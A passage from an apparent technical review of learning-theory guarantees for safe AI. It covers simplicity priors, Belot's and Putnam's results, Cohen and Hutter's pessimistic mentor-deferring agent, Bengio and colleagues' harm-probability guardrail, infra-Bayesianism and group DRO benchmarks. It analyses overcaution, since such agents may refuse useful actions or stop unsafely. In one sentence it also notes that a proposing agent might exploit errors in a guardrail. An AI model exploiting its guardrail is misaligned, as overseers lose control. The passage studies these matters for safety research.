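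For optimisation, Everitt and his coauthors prove that weighting by simplicity gives a free lunch once the search space is large enough. For example, if a prize is hidden in one of many boxes, its location takes few bits to describe when it is in the first box, but usually takes about as many bits as are needed to write the box's number. The weighting therefore makes boxes with simple numbers more likely to hold the prize, and a searcher can gain by trying them first.

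The gain is limited, however, because the expected number of boxes a searcher must open still grows in proportion to the number of boxes. If there are $N$ boxes and a single prize, its position takes only about $\log_2 N$ bits, so all $N$ positions together keep at least some fixed share $c$ of the total weight, however large $N$ is. Opening an empty box gives no hint about where the prize is. If all positions are equally likely, the search takes $(N+1)/2$ attempts on average, so under the universal prior it takes at least

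$$c\,\frac{N+1}{2}$$

With a million boxes and a share of 1 in 1,000, the average would be at least 500. This limit applies to every search procedure, even one that no computer could carry out. Everitt and colleagues warn against reading too much into the result, because the share may be very small.

A related theorem by Everitt and colleagues is more troubling for replacing the worst case with an average. For any computable search procedure, a short program can simulate the procedure on every possible problem and output the one on which it does worst. This problem's complexity is at most the length of the search procedure plus a constant, however large the search space is. The worst problem therefore keeps a fixed minimum weight, and average performance can't be better than a fixed fraction of the worst performance. For a procedure that takes 100 bits to describe, they put that fraction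 at around $2^{-100}$, so the theorem matters only if the worst case is astronomically bad or grows without limit.

Prediction is easier than search because a predictor sees the next bit whatever it predicted. A searcher sees only the contents of the boxes it opens, so it has to choose between gathering information and opening the most promising box.

### Do real data and neural networks share the preference?

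This weighting matters in practice only if simple environments are more likely in the real world. Goldblum and colleagues, who ruled out equal weights by compressing real labels, also tested whether neural networks are biased towards simplicity.

Their compression method works with any classifier that outputs probabilities. If the classifier gives the correct label a probability of $p$, storing that label takes about $-\log_2 p$ bits, which is 0.15 bits at 90 percent but 1 bit at 50 percent. The total for all the labels, plus the size of the compressed network, is an upper limit on the complexity of the labels. On a large enough dataset, any network that predicts even slightly better than chance saves more bits than it takes to store. Goldblum and colleagues also prove that if the labels are random, then with high probability no classifier of limited size can noticeably beat chance on a large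 dataset.

They then tested whether a network built for one kind of data also suits another. They took tables of data on subjects such as airline delays and clicks on advertisements, turned each row into a small image with one pixel per column, and trained an image recognition network on these images. Neighbouring pixels had nothing to do with each other, so the network's design was of no help, but it still did well. Simplicity explained most of this success, according to a bound that holds with probability at least $1-\delta$:

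$$R(h) \leq \hat{R}(h) + \sqrt{\frac{K(h)\ln 2 + \ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

Here $R(h)$ is the risk of the trained network $h$, $\hat{R}(h)$ is its average loss on the $n$ training examples, and $K(h)$ is its complexity. If a network compresses to 1,000 bits and was trained on 100,000 examples, its risk is at most 0.06 above its training loss, with 99 percent confidence. The bounds that Goldblum and colleagues calculated for their networks were close to the errors they measured on test data. Like the bound for empirical risk minimisation, this one requires the test examples to come from the same distribution as the training examples.

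Language models showed a similar bias towards simplicity. Goldblum and colleagues generated number sequences from short formulas built with addition, multiplication and integer division, such as $(2+i) \times i$, which gives 0, 3, 8, 15 and so on. The average probability that GPT-3 gave to a sequence fell exponentially with the length of the shortest formula for it, and larger versions of GPT-3 gave simple sequences a higher probability than much smaller versions did. GPT-2 gave higher probabilities to repetitive sequences of ten symbols even before training, when its parameters were random, and training strengthened this bias.

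These results are good evidence against equal weights, but weaker evidence for the universal prior. No program can calculate Kolmogorov complexity, so the experiments used upper bounds on it or simple languages in which the shortest formula is easy to find. People also tend to collect datasets in which they expect to find a pattern, so the datasets aren't a random sample of what a system may meet. Goldblum and colleagues acknowledge that transformers, the type of network behind most language models, do a limited amount of computation for each input. Transformers therefore can't carry out many short programs, and on some problems with a recursive structure they learn shortcuts that generalise poorly.

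### What a weighted guarantee says about one environment

Suppose a designer manages to prove that the total loss over all environments, weighted by simplicity, is at most 0.001:

$$\sum_e 2^{-K(e)} L(e) \leq 0.001$$

where $L(e)$ is the loss in environment $e$ and lies between 0 and 1. Since no term can exceed the total, the loss in a particular environment is at most $0.001 \times 2^{K(e)}$. This is 0.032 for an environment with a complexity of 5 bits and 0.512 for one of 9 bits. At 10 bits the limit is 1.024, so the system may fail completely there without violating the guarantee.

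At 8 bits per character, ten bits is barely more than a single character of ordinary text. Goldblum and colleagues mention an image recognition model whose code fits into 280 characters, or 2,240 bits, and a realistic environment would surely need more. To rule out complete failure in an environment of 2,240 bits, the designer would have to bring the total below about $10^{-674}$, which no feasible amount of testing could confirm.

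A designer could give hospitals or motorways more weight by using a language with short names for them. But the designer would then be choosing the important environments from knowledge of the application, as in ordinary robust optimisation.

Solomonoff's bound is much more informative because it applies to each environment separately and grows in proportion to $K$, whereas the limit from the weighted total grows exponentially with $K$. The bounds differ because Solomonoff's predictor gets feedback. It learns from every bit which environments to discard, and a low initial weight adds to its error bound only once.

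The bound on the predictor's total errors is little comfort if one of them is irreversible. Lattimore and Hutter note that the bound doesn't indicate when the errors happen. A button might do nothing the first 734,210 times somebody presses it and flood the building the next time. Describing this button takes only about 20 bits more than describing one that never does anything, plus a few bits for the rule. After 734,210 harmless presses, the predictor would almost certainly expect the next one to be harmless too. Its error would add at most 1 to a total that may be in the hundreds, so the theorem would still hold.

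An agent faces a further difficulty because it sees only the consequences of the actions it takes. If it must open one of two valves, and the programs for the two possible traps are equally long, the universal prior gives each trap a probability of one half. The agent then has a 50 percent chance of ruin, the same as under the worst-case criterion.

### The choice of computer

An object's complexity depends on the computer, or programming language, that runs the programs. For any two universal computers, there is a constant $c$ such that every object's two complexities differ by at most $c$ bits, because a program for one computer also runs on the other once we add an interpreter. This difference is tolerable for prediction, since a 1,000-bit interpreter adds at most 347 to Solomonoff's bound, which hardly matters over a billion predictions.

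But the constant can be as large as we like, and a difference of $c$ bits can change a weight by a factor of $2^c$. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) point out in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that a contrived language can encode any chosen object as the single symbol 0.

In 2015, Jan Leike and Marcus Hutter described how badly the choice of universal computer can affect AIXI, Hutter's theoretical agent, which always takes the action with the highest expected future reward under a universal prior. For any fixed behaviour, such as doing nothing, there is a universal computer on which a very short program produces an environment that gives ordinary rewards as long as the agent sticks to that behaviour, and no reward ever again once it does anything else.

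Suppose this harsh environment has 99 percent of the weight, and doing nothing earns 5 percent of the maximum reward. Taking any action is then worth at most 1 percent of the maximum, so the agent does nothing. As long as it does nothing, the harsh environment and its harmless counterpart produce the same observations, so experience never changes their relative weights and the agent may do nothing forever. It can predict its rewards perfectly throughout, so its predictions would not reveal the problem.

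This prior is as universal as any other, since it gives every computable environment some weight. Ruling it out because it uses a strange computer would require a standard for which computers are reasonable. Armstrong and Mindermann describe the equivalent question for languages as a long-standing open problem, though Lattimore and Hutter expect the constants to be fairly small on natural machines. A poor choice of computer eventually stops affecting a predictor, but it determines how likely an agent considers traps, and the agent may be unable to test for a trap without stepping into one.

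### No computer can run the ideal predictor

No program can calculate Kolmogorov complexity. If one could, a slightly longer program could go through all strings in order and print the first one with a complexity above a million bits. But this program would be far shorter than a million bits, so the string it printed would have a complexity below a million bits, which is a contradiction.

A computer can still find upper bounds on a string's complexity by running programs for longer and longer and noting when one outputs the string. The bound eventually reaches the true value, but in general nobody can tell when it has. Belot (2020) points out in *Absolutely No Free Lunches!* that Solomonoff's predictions have a similar defect. A computer can produce a series of estimates that converges to the right probability, but it cannot generally determine how close the current estimate is. Lattimore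 and Hutter suggest standard compression programs as a practical substitute for exact complexities.

Any substitute that a computer can run is vulnerable to an argument the philosopher Hilary Putnam published in 1963. For any program that predicts the next bit, there is a sequence in which every bit is the opposite of what the program predicts, so the program gets every bit wrong. The sequence is computable, because running the program and flipping its predictions generates it, and its complexity is at most that of the program plus a small constant. A different program can learn this sequence and everything the original could learn, but the same construction gives another sequence that the new program gets entirely wrong.

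Solomonoff's predictor is exempt from the argument only because it isn't computable. The sequence that contradicts it at every step isn't computable either, so his bound doesn't apply to that sequence.

Belot asks how common failure is when both the learner and the sequence are computable. A learner succeeds on a sequence if it eventually stops making mistakes. Belot also considers a more lenient standard, which requires only that the share of mistakes shrink to zero. Every computable learner succeeds on infinitely many computable sequences and fails on infinitely many. These two infinite sets are the same size, so counting sequences can't show whether failure is more common than success.

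He therefore compares the two sets using a game in which two players take turns adding bits to a string forever. The set of sequences on which a learner succeeds is negligible, in Belot's sense, if the player who moves second has a computable strategy that always keeps the final sequence out of that set. Such a strategy exists for every computable learner, even under the lenient standard. If the string is 1,000 bits long, for example, the second player adds 1,000 more, each the opposite of the learner's prediction. At least half of the learner's predictions up to that point are then wrong. The second player doubles the string's length in this way on every turn, so the share of mistakes never settles at zero.

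Belot also shows that no learner is best. For each computable learner, another succeeds on a completely different set of sequences by always predicting the opposite of what the first predicts. He concludes that adopting a method of learning amounts to "a bet about what the world is like".

Allowing a learner to get stuck makes more difference to what it can learn than allowing it to make occasional mistakes. Consider the sequences that begin with $k$ ones and a zero and are the output of program number $k$ on some fixed list. A learner can succeed on all of them by reading off $k$ and running that program to predict each bit. The set of these sequences is not negligible. On other data, however, program number $k$ may run forever without producing the next bit, so the learner would never answer.

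Defenders of simplicity weighting can accept Belot's theorems, because a set that is negligible in his sense can still be probable. His proofs use the fact that every probability distribution over infinite sequences assigns probability 1 to some set that is negligible in the ordinary version of the game, where strategies need not be computable. Under the universal prior, the weights of all computable sequences have a finite sum, so a finite list of them accounts for 99 percent of that weight. Another of Belot's results implies that some computable learner succeeds on every sequence on the list. However, no general method can compile the list, since it would have to determine which programs produce output forever. The remaining 1 percent also contains infinitely many environments, and the learner may fail in any number of them.

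### Simplicity and what people want

The criteria so far assume a known loss function. If a system has to work out from people's behaviour what they want, the loss function itself is uncertain, and Armstrong and Mindermann prove that a preference for simple explanations is not enough to determine it.

They describe a person by a reward function $R$, which represents what she wants, and a planner $p$, which turns it into behaviour. The planner includes all her habits, biases and mistakes. Her policy, meaning her behaviour in every situation, is $\pi = p(R)$. A machine that already knows this policy completely can predict everything she will do, so further observation is useless. It still has to split the policy into a planner and a reward function, and for every possible reward function some planner produces exactly this policy.

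A woman who regularly buys chocolate, for example, may like it and be good at getting what she wants, or she may hate it and be systematically bad at getting what she wants. The second explanation reverses the reward and uses a planner that reverses it back. Armstrong and Mindermann show that in any reasonable language this double reversal takes only a few extra bits, so the two explanations are about equally complex.

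Some absurd explanations are among the simplest of all:

- She wants nothing, and her planner produces the policy $\pi$ whatever the reward is.
- She wants only to do exactly what $\pi$ prescribes in each situation, and she always takes the action with the highest immediate reward.
- She wants to avoid doing what $\pi$ prescribes, and she always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward.

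Each of these three explanations takes only slightly more bits to describe than the policy itself. Any other explanation must contain enough information to produce the policy, because applying its planner to its reward yields that policy. No explanation can therefore be much simpler than these three.

The claim that the true explanation is *more* complex is a conjecture, which Armstrong and Mindermann support with informal arguments. A realistic account of a person's biases needs a lot of detail. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they were willing to pay for various goods, and the effect was apparently larger for chocolate than for wine. A full account would have to state the size of this effect for each product and each person. People from different cultures also disagree about which behaviour is rational, and the same person may change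 her mind when the questions come in a different order. A reasonable explanation must include a position on what is rational, which the policy alone doesn't determine.

The proofs depend on a language in which operations such as reversing a reward take few bits, and they fail in contrived languages. Two explanations that are about equally complex can also have very different weights. If the reversed explanation takes 10 bits more than the true one, it has about a thousandth of the weight. But the proofs don't show which of the two is simpler, and because both predict the same behaviour, no observation can change the ratio of their weights.

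If the reward function is unrestricted, then whatever the machine does, some reward function gives it at least half of the largest possible regret. Yet people can judge what others want, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share assumptions about what humans value and how they go wrong. They believe these assumptions are more than a preference for simplicity and were not learned from observation alone. They hope that a machine with a few such assumptions built in could learn the rest from data.

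## Guarding against the worst model not yet ruled out

A designer can use a prior and the evidence to decide which models of the world remain plausible, and then prepare for the worst of those models instead of averaging over them. A model here is a complete guess about the environment, such as "the left valve floods the building". The set of plausible models changes with the data, unlike a perturbation set that the designer fixes in advance.

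### Ellsberg's urn and maxmin expected utility

The theory behind this comes from the study of choices like those in Ellsberg's two-urn experiment. Another of his examples shows the difficulty with a single urn of 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other 60 are black or yellow in unknown proportions. Someone draws a ball, and a winning bet pays 90.

| The bet wins on | Average payoff | Lowest possible average |
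|---|---|---|
| Red | 30 | 30 |
| Black | 0 to 60 | 0 |
| Red or yellow | 30 to 90 | 30 |
| Black or yellow | 60 | 60 |

Many people prefer red to black, but also prefer "black or yellow" to "red or yellow". No single probability explains both choices, because the first makes sense only if they expect fewer than 30 black balls, and the second only if they expect more than 30. Ranking the bets by the last column explains both.

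This is the worst-distribution rule from Gilboa and Schmeidler's *Maxmin expected utility* (1989). For a person with a set $C$ of probability distributions, the value of an option $f$ is

$$J(f) = \min_{P \in C} \mathbb{E}_P[u(f)]$$

where $u$ is the utility of the outcome. The set is convex, which means that it includes every mixture of its members.

Gilboa and Schmeidler derived the rule from conditions on a person's preferences. Standard theory requires that combining two options with the same third option never changes which is better. People's choices between bets on Ellsberg's urn violate this condition, because adding yellow as a winning color to the bets on red and black reverses the preference. Yellow balls make up for any shortage of black ones but have no such effect on the bet on red. Gilboa and Schmeidler therefore require the condition only when the third option has a constant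 payoff, which can't offset a shortage.

If a person's preferences meet all the theory's conditions, those preferences determine $C$ uniquely. But the theory doesn't specify which distributions $C$ should include. Someone who is sure that the urn holds at least 20 black and 20 yellow balls still prefers red to black, while someone who is sure of 30 each is indifferent. A learner also needs a rule for shrinking the set as evidence comes in.

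### An agent that assumes the worst of its leading models

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, give such a rule for an agent that gets a reward between 0 and 1 at every step. The agent has a list of models, possibly infinite, each with a prior weight. It can also ask a mentor to act in its place. The mentor may be a human or a policy that the designers know to be safe. Each step goes as follows:

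1. The agent multiplies each model's weight by the probability that the model gave to the latest observation and reward, and rescales the weights so that they add up to one.
2. It ranks the models by weight and takes them from the top until their combined weight exceeds $\beta$, for example 0.95.
3. It finds the policy whose lowest expected reward in any of these models is highest. This lowest reward is the pessimistic value.
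4. It draws one model of the world and one model of the mentor at random, according to their weights, and works out what that mentor would earn in that world.
5. It lets the mentor act if this figure exceeds the pessimistic value by more than a random positive number, or if the pessimistic value is zero. Otherwise it follows its own policy.

Suppose the random number is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 2. If the pessimistic value is 0.4 and the figure for the mentor is 0.9, the mentor acts with 25 percent probability.

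Suppose the four environments in the earlier table of systems P, Q, R and S are now four models, exactly one of which is true, with weights of 0.6, 0.3, 0.09 and 0.01. At $\beta = 0.5$, only the first model counts and P is best. At higher values, the choices match those of the quantile criterion. S is best at 0.95, where the fourth model does not count, and Q is best at 0.995.

New evidence can bring back a model that has dropped out. If the agent makes an observation that is 100 times as likely under the fourth model as under the others, that model's weight rises from 1 percent to about 50 percent. Q is then the best choice even at $\beta = 0.95$.

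The agent with two valves also does better than before. If both models are in the set, opening either valve might end all reward. Cohen and Hutter's agent considers only policies that don't randomise, so the pessimistic value is zero and the mentor acts. Deferring to the mentor helps only if the mentor knows which valve is the trap.

### Why it avoids unprecedented events

Cohen and Hutter's main safety theorem covers any event $E$ that a program can recognise, within certain limits of time and memory, from the history of actions and observations. Nobody has to describe the event to the agent. With a probability of at least

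$$1 - \frac{1-\beta}{c_E\,w(\mu)}$$

the agent never causes $E$ for the first time. Either the mentor causes it or it never happens. Here $w(\mu)$ is the prior weight of the true environment, which has to be on the list. The proof also explains the constant $c_E$:

1. The list includes a doomsday model that matches the true environment until $E$ happens and gives no reward ever after. Its weight is $c_E$ times that of the true model.
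2. As long as $E$ hasn't happened, the two models predict the same things, so this ratio never changes.
3. The chance that the true model's weight ever falls to a tenth of its starting value is at most one tenth, and likewise for any other fraction. If $\beta$ is close enough to 1, the doomsday model therefore probably stays in the set.
4. While it is there, any action that causes $E$ has a pessimistic value of zero. The agent chooses something else, or lets the mentor act if every option is worth zero.

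The required $\beta$ can be very close to 1. If the true model has a prior weight of 0.01 and $c_E$ is 0.001, keeping the chance of failure below 1 percent requires a $\beta$ of 0.9999999. Cohen and Hutter point out that the mentor could act alone for a while first, which would raise the weight of the true model, but that wouldn't change $c_E$ because the same observations fit the doomsday model equally well. $c_E$ depends on how hard the event is to describe, so designers who can't describe the catastrophe they fear can only guess how large $\beta$ has to be.

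The theorem applies to good events as well as bad ones, so an agent that won't cause the first flood may also refuse to be the first to do something useful. The theorem also gives no protection against a second flood, since a reward after the first one rules out the doomsday model.

Even so, the agent can outperform its mentor. Cohen and Hutter prove that in the long run its policy is worth at least as much as the mentor's, and that the probability of asking the mentor falls to zero. In one of their examples, the mentor tosses a fair coin to choose between an action that earns 1 and another that earns 1/2, and the agent ends up choosing the better action more than half the time. These results hold in the limit, with no bound on how long the agent takes to get there.

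### A ceiling on the probability of harm

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, use a similar set for a guardrail, a program that blocks an action if the probability of harm might be too high. They imagine a committee in which one unknown member has the correct theory of the world. The others can outvote her, but the committee's highest estimate of the probability of harm is never lower than hers.

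To keep the set of theories small, the method ranks them by their current weight. A theory stays in the set if it has at least a share $\alpha$ of the combined weight of itself and all those ranked above it. With weights of 0.6, 0.3, 0.09 and 0.01, the shares are 1, 0.33, 0.09 and 0.01. Suppose these theories put the probability of harm from some action at 0.1, 0.2, 1 and 40 percent. At $\alpha = 0.05$ the first three theories stay, and the ceiling on the probability of harm is 1 percent. At $\alpha = 0.005$ all four stay and the ceiling is 40 percent, although the weighted average is only about 0.6 percent.

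Let $I^\alpha$ be the set, $\tau^*$ the true theory and $\delta$ the chance of error that the designer accepts. If $\alpha$ is smaller than $\delta$ times the prior weight of $\tau^*$, then with a probability of at least $1-\delta$,

$$P(\text{harm} \mid \tau^*) \leq \max_{i \in I^\alpha} P(\text{harm} \mid \tau_i)$$

at all times and for every action. The data need not be independent draws from one distribution, and the proof again relies on the true theory rarely losing much of its weight. With 1,024 equally weighted theories and a $\delta$ of 5 percent, $\alpha$ has to be below about 0.00005.

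Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrail in a simulated game in which an agent chooses among ten actions up to 25 times. The game explodes if a reward exceeds a certain level, so seeking reward conflicts with safety. When $\alpha$ was close to zero, the guardrail blocked almost every action, and both explosions and rewards were low. When $\alpha$ was close to one, the guardrail blocked very little and explosions were frequent. Values in between did about as well as averaging over the theories, sometimes better and sometimes worse.

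With a large $\alpha$, the ceiling was above the true probability of an explosion for most actions, but these were mainly the less dangerous ones. For actions with a 50 percent chance of an explosion, the ceiling was usually too low. Even a guardrail that used the true theory allowed many explosions at a threshold of 10 percent, since 25 actions with a 10 percent risk each have about a 93 percent chance of causing at least one explosion.

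### When no model is exactly right

Both theorems assume that the truth has some prior weight. Suppose that harm occurs at random in 50 percent of cases, but the only two theories put it at 40 and 70 percent. After 1,000 cases, the 40 percent theory will almost certainly have nearly all the weight, because it fits the data better. The ceiling is then 40 percent, and more data only reinforce the mistake. Bengio and colleagues note that if the truth is missing and the data are independent, the weight moves to the theories closest to the truth. The closest theory can still understate the harm, as it does here.

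Adding a 50 percent theory would solve the problem here. The problem is much harder to solve if the environment is more complex than anything the agent can compute, for example because it contains other agents like itself. Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel (who writes as Diffractor) introduced infra-Bayesianism, a theory of learning for such cases, in 2020. The first account of it is their *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*.

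The main idea is that a hypothesis may be incomplete. "Harm occurs in between 40 and 70 percent of cases" can be true when every exact theory on the list is false. "Every other bit is 0" is also incomplete, because it leaves the remaining bits open. Formally, such a hypothesis is a set of distributions, and the agent values a policy by its lowest expected reward over the set. Diffractor and Vanessa call whatever picks the worst case "Murphy". The agent can still have a prior over hypotheses and learn which of them hold.

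This weakens the assumption about the truth but doesn't remove it, because one hypothesis still has to be both true and narrow enough to be useful. The hypothesis "anything may happen" is always true, but no guarantee follows from it, for the same reason that no learner does well in every possible environment.

Learning with such sets takes more than updating each member separately. Diffractor and Vanessa show this with an agent that sees a fair coin land and then says "heads" or "tails". In environment A, it earns 1 for naming the side it sees and 0 otherwise. In environment B, if the coin shows tails, it earns 0.5 whatever it says; if the coin shows heads, it earns 1 for saying "tails" and 0 for saying "heads".

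| Plan | Average in A | Average in B | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always say "tails" | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| Say what the coin shows | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Always saying "tails" has the best worst case of all plans that don't randomise. But suppose the coin shows heads and the agent looks only at what it can still earn. Each answer earns 1 in one environment and 0 in the other, so the agent has no reason to stick to its plan.

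The remedy is to record what the plan would have earned, on average, from the outcome that didn't happen, which is 0.5 in A and 0.25 in B. Saying "tails" is then worth 0.5 in A and 0.25 + 0.5 = 0.75 in B, while saying "heads" is worth 1 in A and 0.25 in B. The worst cases are the same as before the toss, so the agent sticks to its plan. This is why each distribution in an infra-Bayesian set comes with a scale factor and an added constant.

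Most results so far concern bandits, problems in which a learner repeatedly picks one of several options, called arms, and sees the result. In *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024), Kosoy replaced the usual distribution for each arm with a set of distributions, and proved for a large class of problems that regret over $T$ rounds grows in proportion to $\sqrt{T}$. Appel and Kosoy extended such bounds to a wider range of decision problems in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (2025).

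Regret has a less demanding meaning here, because it compares the learner's reward with the reward that the best arm *guarantees* under the true hypothesis. Suppose one arm gives an average reward between 0.3 and 0.7, and another between 0.4 and 0.8. The best guarantee is 0.4, so a learner that averages 0.4 a round has no regret, even if the first arm would have averaged 0.7 throughout.

These learners are also less cautious than Cohen and Hutter's agent. Those in Kosoy and Pathak's *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (2026) assume the worst within a hypothesis but are optimistic about which hypothesis is true. They try the arm that might offer the best guarantee and revise their beliefs if the results are worse than expected. As with expert advice, this works only if the learner can start afresh after a mistake.

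### Guarantees relative to a world model

David Dalrymple and colleagues proposed building whole AI systems around such guarantees in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). Their approach combines a world model, which describes how the system affects its surroundings, a safety specification, which defines what must not happen, and a verifier, which produces a quantitative guarantee that the system meets the specification. The world model may be a set of models or a distribution over them. It can be incomplete, but it should cover every effect that matters to the specification and be conservative where feasible. Bengio and colleagues offer their ceiling as a possible verifier for a machine-learned world model.

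The guarantee depends on the world model. A verifier might prove from a plan of the pipes that a robot will never flood a certain room. If the plan leaves out a pipe, the proof is still valid, but the robot could flood the room. Suppose the verified probability of harm is at most 0.1 percent, and the designers are 98 percent sure that the model includes everything relevant. They can then conclude only that the overall probability of harm is at most about 2.1 percent. Nearly all of that comes from doubt about the model, so proving a tighter bound would hardly lower it.

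Work from 2026 shows that much remains to be done on that part. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) argues that agents should learn a predictive model together with a symbolic summary that a program can check. It cites early evidence that the error of such summaries can be measured, but presents the overall approach as a vision for future research. Yu's survey *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) warns that accurate predictions are not enough to show that a world model is safe, because mistakes in observation, memory, planning or control can also lead to dangerous decisions.

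### Mentors and computing power

A cautious system needs a fallback for when no option looks safe. Cohen and Hutter's agent turns to its mentor, but their theorem doesn't rule out the mentor causing the catastrophe. The mentor also has to be available at every step and able to cope with unfamiliar situations. Bengio and colleagues' game ends when the guardrail blocks every action. Stopping is harmless in a game, but it can be dangerous elsewhere, such as when a car stops in the fast lane of a motorway.

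Cohen and Hutter's agent also requires so much computation that it is practical only with very simple models. Bengio and colleagues suggest training a neural network to estimate the weights of theories, but finding the set of plausible theories is much harder than estimating their weights. The estimates would also contain errors, which the agent that proposes actions might learn to exploit.

Kosoy and Pathak have the most precise results on this question. For bandits whose arms and outcomes each fill a ball and are linked by linear equations, they give an algorithm whose running time grows polynomially with the size of the problem and whose regret grows roughly in proportion to $\sqrt{T}$. The problem becomes NP-hard if the outcomes instead fill a simplex (a triangle or its equivalent in more dimensions), or if the arms fill a general shape with flat faces. Finding the arm with the best guarantee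 is then hard even when the true hypothesis is already known.

### The price of a wider set

A wider set makes the agent more cautious. At $\beta = 1$, Cohen and Hutter's set would include every model with nonzero weight. If the list of models is rich enough, one of them predicts no reward from now on whatever the agent does, so the pessimistic value would always be zero and the mentor would choose every action. For any smaller $\beta$, the models' predictions about the results of the agent's own behaviour converge, but nobody has a bound on how long this takes.

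In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) used a small experiment to measure how much reward an agent gives up by guarding against the worst case. The agent chooses between two arms, one that gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 and another that gives the same reward with probability 0.3. In a risky world, but not in a safe one, the better arm also occasionally loses 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent does not assign a probability to the world being risky and prepares for the worse of the two cases. The Bayesian agents start with a probability that the world is risky and maximise expected reward.

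| Share of risky worlds | Agent | Runs with a catastrophe | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expects 99% | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expects 1% | 65% | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian, expects 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 |

The infra-Bayesian agent did no better than a Bayesian agent with the right prior, but it had the advantage of not needing that prior. The Bayesian agent with a badly wrong prior suffered a catastrophe in most runs.

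In mostly safe worlds, the agent's caution lost it nearly everything it could have gained from the better arm. Its regret of 39.6 is equivalent to choosing the worse arm 99 times, since each such choice in a safe world adds 0.4 on average. The caution did avoid a catastrophe that the Bayesian agent met in 1.5 percent of runs. The cautious agent was also unlikely to discover that its caution was unnecessary, because the evidence could only come from the arm it avoided. A mentor willing to try that arm could have provided this evidence.

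## Does robustness reach environments outside the set?

Every guarantee so far covers only environments that the designer listed, sampled or gave some weight. The no-free-lunch theorems rule out a general guarantee for the rest, but a system might still do better there in practice. A self-driving car trained for fog and ice may also cope with smoke. Only experiments can show how often this happens.

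### Rare groups inside the set

The best results for worst-case training come from tests on environments inside the set. Sagawa and colleagues tested group DRO, which gives more weight to the groups with the highest loss, on three datasets. One was the dataset of water birds and land birds described earlier. In CelebA, the system has to tell blond from dark hair in photographs of celebrities, and only 1,387 of the 162,770 training photographs show blond men. In MultiNLI, it has to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Words like "never" often appear with contradictions in the training data, so the rarest group contains sentences that follow despite including such a word.

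The figures are accuracies in percent on new examples from the same groups.

| Collection and training | Worst group, ordinary | Worst group, group DRO | Average, ordinary | Average, group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds, full training | 60.0 | 76.9 | 97.3 | 97.4 |
| Birds, strong penalty | 21.3 | 84.6 | 95.7 | 96.6 |
| Birds, stopped early | 6.7 | 86.0 | 93.8 | 93.2 |
| Hair colour, full training | 41.1 | 41.1 | 94.8 | 94.7 |
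| Hair colour, strong penalty | 37.8 | 86.7 | 95.8 | 93.5 |
| Hair colour, stopped early | 25.0 | 88.3 | 94.6 | 91.8 |
| Sentences, full training | 65.7 | 66.4 | 82.5 | 82.0 |
| Sentences, stopped early | 66.0 | 77.7 | 82.8 | 81.4 |

After full training, all the networks got at least 99 percent of the training examples right even in their worst group, so group DRO normally needs early stopping or a strong penalty on large parameters. On the bird images, though, the worst group gained 17 points without either.

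A network that can't fit every example gets some wrong, and under ordinary training those errors fall on the rare group, which is why accuracy there dropped to 6.7 percent for birds. Comparing the two methods under these conditions exaggerates the gap between them. It is fairer to compare each method's best result on each collection. Group DRO still does much better, by 26 points for birds, 47 for hair colour and 12 for sentences.

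Overfitting is also worse for rare groups. With a strong penalty, group DRO's accuracy on birds was 15.4 points lower in testing than in training for the smallest group and 1 point lower for the largest. So Sagawa and colleagues also tried adding $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to each group's training loss, where $n_g$ is the number of examples in the group and $C$ is a constant. With $C = 1$, this adds 0.13 for a group of 56 examples and 0.02 for a group of 3,500.

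Group DRO remains competitive on these collections. In *SAGE* (2026), its worst-group accuracy is 89.9 percent for birds and 88.9 for hair colour. DFR, which retrains only the last layer of an ordinary network, reaches 92.9 and 88.3. In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026), group DRO usually did better than DFR but gained less than two other correction methods. In one of that study's artificial tests, group DRO raised accuracy on the rare groups from almost zero to about 50 percent but lowered it somewhat on the common ones.

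Much of this success depends on knowing the groups. One method compared in *SAGE* trains twice, the second time with more weight on the examples it got wrong. Its worst-group accuracy for hair colour was 81.1 percent when the designer could use group labels to choose the settings, and 40.6 percent without them. Average accuracy was 88.0 percent in both cases, so it did not reflect the difference.

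Even a small shift outside the set can undo the gains. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) tests methods on data where the groups stay the same but the examples within the rare group change, for instance to a different mix of bird species. Most existing methods lost worst-group accuracy when classifying birds, and one lost about 34.7 percent when classifying hair colour. The paper's own method held up better because its set includes shifts within groups as well as between them, so it too was robust to a kind of shift the designer had included.

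*Superclass-Guided Representation Disentanglement for Spurious Correlation Mitigation* (2025) reports results on Waterbirds-100%, a version of the bird photographs in which every training bird stands on its usual background, so two of the four groups are missing from training. Minimising the conditional value at risk, which only reweights the training examples, raised worst-group accuracy from 46.4 to 58.0 percent. Some robustness therefore reached groups outside the set, but accuracy was only 8 points above the 50 percent expected from random guessing.

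### Tests on new environments

*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) introduced DomainBed, the benchmark suite in which invariant risk minimisation did no better than ordinary training on coloured digits. The suite began with nine algorithms and seven image collections. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz hid one environment at a time, trained on the others and tested on the hidden one. They tried 20 random settings of each algorithm per test environment and repeated the whole study three times, training 45,900 networks in total.

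With settings chosen using only the training environments, ordinary training averaged 67.0 percent accuracy, compared with 65.5 for group DRO and 66.0 for invariant risk minimisation. The best method, which makes the network's internal features vary in the same way in every environment, averaged 67.2.

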